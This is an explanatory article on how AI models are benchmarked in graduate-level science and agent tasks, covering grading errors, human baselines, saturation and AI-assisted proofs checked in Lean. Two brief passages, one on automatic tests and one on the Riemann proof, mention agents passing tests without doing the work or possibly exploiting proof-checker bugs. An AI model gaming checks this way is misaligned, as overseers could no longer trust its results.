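# What AI Models Can Do in Graduate-Level Science and Long Computer Tasks, and What This Says About Job Automation

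## What is being tested, and how is it scored?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text, images and code to produce text, code or commands in response to a request. Specialists call the most capable general models at any given time frontier models. Two abilities of large AI models are directly relevant to forecasts about work: solving scientific problems at graduate level and beyond, and carrying out long computer tasks without help. Researchers measure both mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Different models attempt the same tasks, so their scores can be compared.

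As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks them in that order using a single score that combines many benchmarks. The order can change with the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier ranking by the research group Epoch AI and finds OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's ahead in software. Much of the published evidence covers the previous releases, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

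### One answer, or many steps

In the simplest kind of test, the model answers a question and a grader marks the answer. Nothing the model does changes the question, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next.

An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps with tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands), a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. Suppose a user wants to book the cheapest morning flight from Lisbon to Geneva. The model receives the request and a picture of the screen, and outputs an instruction to click on an airline's search box and type in the two cities. Software around the model carries out the instruction and sends back a new picture, which shows a list of flights. The model picks the cheapest one before noon, fills in the passenger's name and clicks on the payment button. The next picture contains an error message because the site also requires a date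 of birth. The model finds the date in the user's profile, enters it and clicks again. Before reporting back, it checks that the reservation appears in the list of current bookings.

This cycle of observing, acting and checking may run for a handful of steps or for thousands. It lets an agent recover from errors, as with the date of birth, but it also lets errors spread. If the model had chosen the wrong day at the start, the user would have a useless ticket even if every later step had gone perfectly. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also uses flight booking as an example. It distinguishes the agent's closing message, which may be that the flight is booked, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

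The harness is the software that passes pictures to the model, carries out its clicks, supplies its instructions and tools, and sets its limits. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading rejected correct answers, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the grading. Because the harness can affect the score, some testers name it alongside the model, as Artificial Analysis (2026) did when it reported a coding score for Claude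 Fable 5.1 "in Claude Code", Anthropic's coding harness.

Chance also affects the results, because the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent completes a certain task 75% of the time and tries it three times, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the probability that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The higher figure is more relevant when someone can pick out the good attempt and discard the rest, and the lower one when every attempt reaches a customer, as at a customer service desk.

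### Four ways of scoring

Some tasks are checkable, meaning that a rule, a test or a proof checker can quickly show whether an attempt succeeded. Testers score these with answer keys and automatic tests. Other tasks are open-ended, and because no rule can measure the quality of the work, people have to judge it using rubrics and blind comparisons with human work.

The cheapest way to score a test is with an answer key. Each question has one correct answer, perhaps a number or a letter, and a program compares the model's answer with it. The comparison is quick and treats every model alike, but it can reject acceptable answers. One fault in CORE-Bench was that its grader required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. Keys can also contain mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors and ambiguities in the key to one of its tests. A matching answer also reveals little about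 how the model reached it. The model may have guessed, which works a quarter of the time with four options, or the question may have been in its training data, a problem known as contamination.

When a task leaves a finished product, testers can check it automatically. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an agent receives a real problem report from a public software project. The grader then runs the project's own tests, and the repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking anything that worked before. In OSWorld, agents operate a whole desktop computer, and scripts inspect files, settings and databases after the agent finishes. Both methods let the agent choose how to complete the task.

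But an automatic test covers only what its author thought of. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could fail for saving a script in the wrong place even though the instructions didn't say where to save it. Artificial Analysis had to change the grading of a scientific programming test so that correct but slow code wouldn't fail. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that would have served the customer better than the expected solution. Code can also pass every test and still be so messy that no colleague would want to maintain it, and some agents find ways to pass without doing the work.

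A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to assess a piece of work. The grader may be a human expert or, for speed, another AI model. An AI grader can handle answers that are missing from an answer key, but it may mark the same work differently each time. Anthropic advises checking AI graders regularly against expert judgement.

The scoring rule makes a large difference to the headline score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and reported the share of criteria that each model met. The leading models averaged 65%. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of professional questions about long documents, gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led it in September with 33.2%. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the answers were proportionally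 worse. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria for each document, and a model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, with its misses scattered at random, would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. The stricter rule is often a better measure of whether an employer could use the work, because a report with one serious error goes back to its author even if the rest is correct.

Neither count covers a point that the rubric leaves out. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells data to AI developers, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly worked out that either date would meet the residence requirement for a large tax exemption, but it didn't mention that her right to the exemption would expire around the end of August 2027. She would need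 to know this if the sale fell through or was delayed. A rubric that covered only Anna's question would give the answer full marks, so catching the omission would require a separate line about the deadline.

In a blind comparison, a judge, usually someone experienced in the field, receives two pieces of work on the same assignment, one by a professional and one by an AI, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. The AI's score is the share of cases in which its work wins or ties. This method avoids having to list in advance every quality that good work should have. However, expert judges are slow and expensive, and a judge with an hour to spare may miss an error that would take a day to find. The score also depends on the professional's work, so a model can beat a hurried professional with work that no client should accept, or lose to an excellent one with adequate work. Presentation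 can also influence the judge's choice. Artificial Analysis uses paired comparison in its own test of office work, AA-Briefcase, and rates analysis and presentation separately. GPT-6 Astra rated higher than its predecessor on analysis but lower on presentation, so a judge with only one overall vote could have preferred either model.

### Comparing with people

A score of 70% means little until one knows how people do on the same tasks. A human baseline is the score or time of people who attempted those tasks under stated conditions, though reports often omit the conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, about 28 more gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit.

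Researchers measured how much testing conditions affect human scores by having 153 people answer 960 questions about images under four conditions. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after seeing it. Average accuracy on the full set ranged from 67% in the hardest condition to 81% in the easiest, and the gap reached 24 points on one of the ten source benchmarks. Of the 20 AI models that took the same questions, 13 beat the people who saw the image only briefly, but only 6 beat those who read the question first and had unlimited time. Even the easiest condition did not show the best people can do, because participants could not zoom in on small details. The effect may not be the same size for a week of laboratory analysis as for quick questions about images, but longer work has more conditions that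 can vary.

Comparisons between models and people depend partly on the tools the people can use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, compared its agent with two people per task and let those people use an AI coding assistant. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. The comparison is fair in that programmers now work with such assistants, but it doesn't show how the agent would compare with someone working without one. Two people per task is also a very small sample.

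*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a study of how agents learn unfamiliar games, had a very different baseline. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools. They were paid, with bonuses for the highest scores, and the study compared the agents with the best one, three or five players. The best of 30 students with an incentive to score well set a far higher bar than the average of 30 students paid a flat rate. A report could call either one "human level", and readers can judge that choice only if the report discloses it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, therefore lists details to disclose, including the number of participants, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, any differences from the AI's test, and a reason for any summary figure other than the mean or the measure used for the model.

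### When a benchmark stops separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores cluster well below that level, they call this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still separate the scores. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, so a benchmark can remain unsaturated after all the models pass the human baseline, if their scores still differ measurably.

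To measure saturation, the study takes the gap between the best score and the fifth best on a benchmark. It divides this gap by its standard error, the difference expected from chance, to get a ratio R, and defines the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

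That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. It uses the square root of that number so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A benchmark with 400 questions, a best score of 94% and a fifth-best score of 91% then has an index of 0.88, which is high. With all 400 questions in the formula, the index is 0.07, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. They also found less saturation among larger benchmarks, which the formula partly guarantees. Keeping the questions secret gave no protection against saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret.

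When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, testers replace it with a harder one. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, from its index in September 2026 for this reason. Scores on the harder benchmark start low. A model that scores 90% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one has not become worse, and scores that stay at 90% on the old one are not evidence that progress has stopped.

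### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Benchmarks measure performance on tasks, but predictions about automation are usually about jobs. A task is a single piece of work with a result, such as working out when Anna should sell her flat. A job is everything one person does and is responsible for in a particular post. A tax adviser's job includes noticing what clients have failed to ask, chasing missing records, training a junior colleague and taking the blame when a return is wrong. An occupation is a group of similar jobs across employers, such as tax adviser, and official statistics usually count workers by occupation.

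A job is fully automated when AI does all of its tasks to the employer's standard and no person has to do or correct any of the work. A chatbot that drafts letters for an adviser assists the adviser but doesn't replace them. If AI did nine tenths of the adviser's tasks, the job would change a great deal, but a person would still have to do the rest and correct the AI's mistakes.

In Epoch AI's experiment, Hong and colleagues judged that every output behind the 65% average would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human employee had submitted it. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they also fell short of the employee standard. However, one task, making basic charts, had already been dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates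 this task in its daily work, but the people who used to make the charts still have the rest of their jobs to do.

Employment can fall without any job meeting the strict definition. If AI took over nine tenths of the work of ten tax advisers, one adviser might handle the rest, and the firm could lay off the other nine even though a person still worked on every client's case.

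## Can models answer graduate-level science questions?

By September 2026, the top models could correctly answer about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, the best-known test of graduate-level science. The highest published score for human experts is about 81%. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. The questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and "Google-proof" means a capable person from outside the field usually gets them wrong, even with a search engine and plenty of time.

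Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, includes a sample physics question. Two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let an experimenter tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts? The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a range of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state the range is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the difference of 10⁻⁴ is large enough. A physicist who remembers the relation can answer in a minute, but an outsider would first have to discover that lifetime and energy are related.

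### How experts built GPQA

David Rein and colleagues, at New York University and Anthropic, released GPQA in November 2023. They hired people who had a doctorate or were working towards one to write questions in their own field. Each question had four options and came with an explanation of the right answer. Another expert in the same field answered it without seeing the key and suggested improvements. The writer then revised the question, and a second expert answered the new version. Three people with expertise in a different field also attempted it, with free use of web search, and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

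If experts in the field disagreed with the answer key, the question might be wrong or ambiguous, and if outsiders got it right, it was too easy to answer or look up. For the Diamond set, the team kept 198 questions that the experts answered correctly but at most one of the three outsiders did.

LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, lists human scores on the larger set from which the Diamond questions come. Experts averaged 65% and the outsiders 34%, while guessing would give 25%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards.

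### Why there are several expert scores

Reports on GPQA Diamond compare models with an expert score of 65%, 70% or 81%, often without explaining the choice. The 65% figure is not a Diamond score, though people often cite it as one. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* does so in its short description of GPQA Diamond.

The experts who took part in building GPQA scored 81.3% on the Diamond questions. Their score is below 100% because the team included both questions that the experts had answered correctly and some that one of the two experts had missed, provided that this expert then understood the mistake.

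Selecting questions in this way makes the experts look better than they are. Suppose both experts have to guess on 100 questions. Each will be right on about 25, and both will be right on about 6. Those 6 enter the set with both experts marked correct, although a new expert who also had to guess would get only one or two of them right. The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the experts are half sure of their answers.

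To avoid this problem, someone has to give the finished set to people who had no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI did this in 2024 with experts who had doctorates, and they averaged 69.7%. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) rounds this to 70%. This figure is probably the better estimate of how an expert would do on first seeing the questions. It is still an average of individuals working alone, and a panel of specialists with a library and a week to work would presumably do better.

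### From 39% to 95%

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when GPQA came out, scored 39%, only slightly better than the outsiders. The table gives that figure as OpenAI reports it, followed by later results measured by Vals AI.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
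| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

When models overtook experts depends on the baseline. o1 beat the fresh experts in late 2024, and o3 beat the higher baseline of 81.3% the following spring. Much of the jump from GPT-4o to o1 came with a new kind of model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Scores then stopped rising. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was still in first place in September 2026, ahead of newer models that do far better on other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.4%, level with Gemini 3.6 Flash and slightly behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small, fast model that costs less than a tenth as much per unit of text. Vals AI has retired the test because it is saturated, and keeps the results only as a record.

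With only 198 questions, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If we treat the questions as a sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions it answers correctly and n is the number of questions. This is the typical distance between the model's score on the sample and its score on the whole pool. For a model that scores 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 92% to 98%.

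A one-point lead amounts to two questions. All models answer the same questions, so a gap between two models comes only from questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are ten such questions, and one model gets six right and the other gets four. If each model were equally likely to be the one that got each question right, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. The top two models in Vals AI's ranking, at 95.45% and 95.20%, are half a question apart, which is possible because Vals AI asks every question both with and without worked examples.

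The way a tester asks the questions can change a model's score by more than chance does. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't publish the wording of their prompts. Scores from different testers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same 198 questions.

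### How many of the questions are faulty?

The last few points may be out of reach because some of the questions are faulty. Epoch AI estimates, according to LabIndex, that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16 of the 198, may be invalid. A scientist who answered the other 182 correctly and matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty ones by luck would score 94%, about the same as the leading models.

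A slightly higher score may be due to luck or contamination. Alternatively, there may be fewer faulty questions than Epoch AI thinks, or many of the faulty ones may have an official answer that a good scientist would still pick as the least bad option.

Another estimate supports the same conclusion, though the available account gives little detail. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a short news summary, describes an independent audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks, which found that up to 12% of the questions had a wrong answer key, a formatting error or more than one correct answer. The best models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. Some of that rise may come from how questions were picked for removal. People looking for faulty questions are likely to start with the ones that good models miss, and removing those raises the score whether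 or not they were faulty. Still, if either estimate is roughly right, the best models now miss very few of the sound questions.

### Harder questions, with wrong answers among them

Well before GPQA was saturated, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, set out to collect harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes their $500,000 prize pool, which offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The resulting benchmark, usually called HLE, has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

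For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first tested every submitted question on several frontier models. They rejected exact-answer questions that the models answered correctly and multiple-choice questions on which the models did better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked these in two rounds. The organisers later removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

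The first models tested on HLE scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Low scores were almost certain, because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer. Selection had also affected the results in GPQA, where it raised the experts' score. The later rise in HLE scores is more informative, since newer models had no part in choosing the original questions. By autumn 2026 the best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, with a margin of 1.9 points either way. The next five models scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, and Scale Labs ranks them all joint second because their margins overlap.

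The models also have to state how confident they are in each answer. At launch, typical models were right less than 10% of the time, and their stated confidence was more than 80 points away from their actual accuracy. This gap, called the calibration error, is now 39 points for the leader and 20 for the runner-up. A scientist who wants to know which answers to double-check might therefore be better off with the runner-up, despite its lower score.

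Rejecting every question that models can answer favors questions with wrong answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and that nearly all of these passed. They would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27%. The true share of wrong keys among the submissions is unknown, but the example shows how a filter for difficulty can greatly increase that share. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

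In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse ran a literature-searching agent on the 321 questions without images and asked independent experts to assess the answers. Published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

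One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this element, all in the laboratory. They expect it would be a solid, and it may not even be chemically "noble". This is a trick trivia question, and a chemist who answered it sensibly would have been marked wrong.

Phan and colleagues replied in a revision of their paper. They organised a new expert review of a subset of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues considered closer to FutureHouse's approach. They added that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level tests, and that doctors often disagree about complex cases.

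Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. The point about doctors is reasonable for questions of clinical judgement, but it is a weaker defence of a benchmark presented as having questions with one indisputable answer, and it doesn't justify the oganesson question. Even at 18%, a chemist or biologist who answered every question correctly would score only about 82% in these subjects. The leading model's overall score is still well below that, so faulty answer keys can't explain most of the models' errors, though they will matter more as scores rise.

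In response to the criticism, the organisers have been correcting HLE-Rolling for a year with the help of outside experts. In September 2026 they released a new version, replacing some of the easier questions with harder ones they had held back. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another version, HLE-Diamond, as a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. Scores on HLE-Diamond and the original HLE aren't comparable, because the questions differ and only some testers include those with images.

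Faulty answer keys are common in other hard benchmarks too. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics test, FrontierMath, after which scores rose but the models' ranking hardly changed, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### From short answers to research problems

The science questions in GPQA and HLE have answers that fit on one line. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced FrontierScience to compare such questions directly with tasks closer to research. The public part has 100 questions in an Olympiad track and 60 in a Research track. OpenAI keeps several hundred more private to detect contamination.

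Former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad questions, which have short answers. One describes a chain of chemical reactions, gives clues such as a molar mass or a molecular formula, and asks for the structures of five compounds. Scientists at doctoral level or above wrote the Research questions, each meant to resemble a task that might come up in a research project. A typical one asks how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based dye changes its electronic structure, spectrum and reactivity, and which synthesis method makes the change possible.

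A ten-point rubric covers both the conclusions and the steps that lead to them, and an answer passes if it earns at least seven points. OpenAI uses GPT-5 as the grader because it considers expert grading too slow at this scale.

GPT-5.2 came first on both tracks at launch, with 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. Gemini 3 Pro effectively tied it on Olympiad with 76%. The Research track has only 60 questions, so the standard error at 25% is between 5 and 6 points, but GPT-5.2's 52-point gap between the tracks is far too large to be chance. These results are a year old, and several newer generations have since replaced the models tested.

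The gap is only a rough measure of the difference between solving exercises and doing research, because the two tracks have different authors and scoring rules. The pass mark alone has a large effect. A model that earned 6.5 points on every Research question would score zero, while one that earned 7 would score 100%. GPT-5.2's score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that it could do a quarter of the work.

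Some rubrics also give points for knowing a particular study. In the dye example, an answer earns one point for describing a synthesis that uses thiolates (sulphur compounds) and explaining how the choice of metal ion affects the product. The question mentions neither, so a chemist who proposed another plausible route would lose the point. OpenAI says that rubrics are less objective than checking a final answer. It also expects the test to be somewhat harder for its own models than for others, because some questions that those models could already solve were discarded.

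CritPt, a physics benchmark, grades answers with a program instead of a rubric. According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists from over 30 institutions wrote its 71 unpublished problems, each modelled on a first research project for someone new to the field. Reviewers spent an average of more than 40 hours on each problem. A problem may take many steps, but its final answer is something the program can check, such as a list of numbers, a formula or a short piece of code that computes a physical quantity. The program accepts any equivalent form of a formula. Every part of the answer must be right, so guessing correctly is very unlikely.

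Models scored very low at first. In November 2025, The Decoder reported that the two best scores were 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.9% for GPT-5.1. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' table for the original problems with 35.7%, or about 25 of the 70 scored problems.

That figure is for the model working without tools, which isn't how a physicist would use it, and the set-up can make a large difference. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* presents an agent harness for physics problems that raised the score of Kimi K2.6, an open model from China, from 8% to 21.4%. With the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.4%, a record at the time.

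CritPt v2, an official revision of CritPt, lets models write and run code. When it came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Each therefore scored at least 43% on the full revised set, more than the best model scores on the original without tools. Corrections to the problems and the ability to run code may each explain some of the difference. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 problems in its overall ranking.

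### Why are the research scores lower?

One reason is that longer problems offer more chances to make a mistake. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step derivation without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). CritPt gives some support to this explanation. Its problems break down into about 190 checkpoints, and in the first round of tests models did better on isolated checkpoints than on whole problems. If accumulated mistakes are the main cause, fairly small gains in reliability will produce large gains on long problems, and letting a model check its work by running code should help a great deal. The CritPt results so far are consistent with this.

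Not every wrong answer comes from a slip, though. OpenAI reviewed the failed answers on FrontierScience and found wrong facts and a poor grasp of specialised concepts, as well as errors of logic and calculation. Running code won't fix a misunderstanding of the physics, because an agent that starts from a wrong assumption can calculate flawlessly and still be wrong.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because testers keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones. GPQA was the hard benchmark in 2023. The best score on CritPt has roughly quadrupled in a year, and the leading models can now solve a third or more of its problems when they can use code. Today's lower scores therefore don't establish a fixed boundary between answering questions and doing research.

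A more lasting difference between these tests and a scientist's work is that in all of the tests, someone else has chosen the problem, supplied the information needed to solve it and worked out the answer in advance. A researcher often spends months finding out which question to ask and whether the data are good enough to answer it. OpenAI acknowledges that FrontierScience doesn't test whether a model can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experimental equipment. It also can't show how a model does on problems whose answers nobody knows in advance, such as the calculations about gluons (the particles that hold quarks together) that Hugging Face says GPT-5.2 Pro contributed to.

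## Can models solve scientific problems that no one has solved?

AI models can solve open problems in mathematics, and during 2026 they settled hundreds, including the most famous one in the field. Nobody knew the answers in advance, so the models can't have memorised them, though they may have memorised most of what went into them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses a spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model repeats a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques in a way that can amount to real research. It is often hard to tell where a particular solution falls.

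The first widely noticed successes came in spring and summer. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three-dimensional space and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. The conjecture says that polynomial formulas of a certain kind can always be reversed by other polynomial formulas. One set of formulas that can't be reversed this way is enough to refute it, and anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample.

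In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The company wrote out its full result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People had already done some of the groundwork. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on the same question at the time, using an approach that two other mathematicians had begun. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November. It received little attention because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

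### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below x never differs from the standard estimate by much more than √x.

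Alpöge's announcement was four pages long, and the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. He had tried to get Claude to write a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first directed the search at an easier version of the problem and later moved it to one in which he thought he could combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That is plausible, but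 to test it, someone would have to give the same model the same problem without Alpöge.

### How can anyone trust a proof that nobody has read?

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that supposed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. The proof it discusses was accepted within a day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) traces the checks on the proof to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how the proof satisfied each one.

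The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. If someone formalises a conjecture about positive whole numbers and forgets the word "positive", a model may "disprove" it with zero as a counterexample. Alpöge proved the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where number theorists had vetted it.

The code must also compile, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file. Then it must prove the intended statement, since an author could redefine a symbol somewhere in 17 million lines and make the theorem trivially true. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement.

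The remaining worry was a bug in Lean itself. AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* a short spike of them that year, in Lean's core and in other proof checkers. Some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless told to, but he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That checker accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official core and several other checkers written by different programmers in different languages.

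People therefore needed to read only the statement, which is a few lines long. This is a large advantage over graduate-level science questions, whose answer keys and rubrics often contain errors. It works only where someone can write down precisely what counts as success.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so months of expert guidance aren't always necessary. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

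Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so the Lean proofs had not yet passed the first of Buzzard's tests.

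The best-known paper in the release proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region that keeps narrowing. The result limits the error in the estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error is now at most about 10²¹, or one twentieth of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis, proved six weeks later, cuts this to about 10¹². OpenAI says its usual procedure did not produce the 7/8 result, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

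A later OpenAI result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Since the 1960s programmers have used a method that takes about n log n steps for n measurements. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough, and that no method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can do better. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) reports that a machine-checked Lean proof covers this result. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new formula gives less than a quarter as many steps. However, such formulas leave out a constant multiplier, and if it is large, the new method may save no time on any signal that people process in practice.

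Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) reports that a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents proved one case of the conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and a computer checked the main theorems. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems.

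### Cryptography, physics and the laboratory
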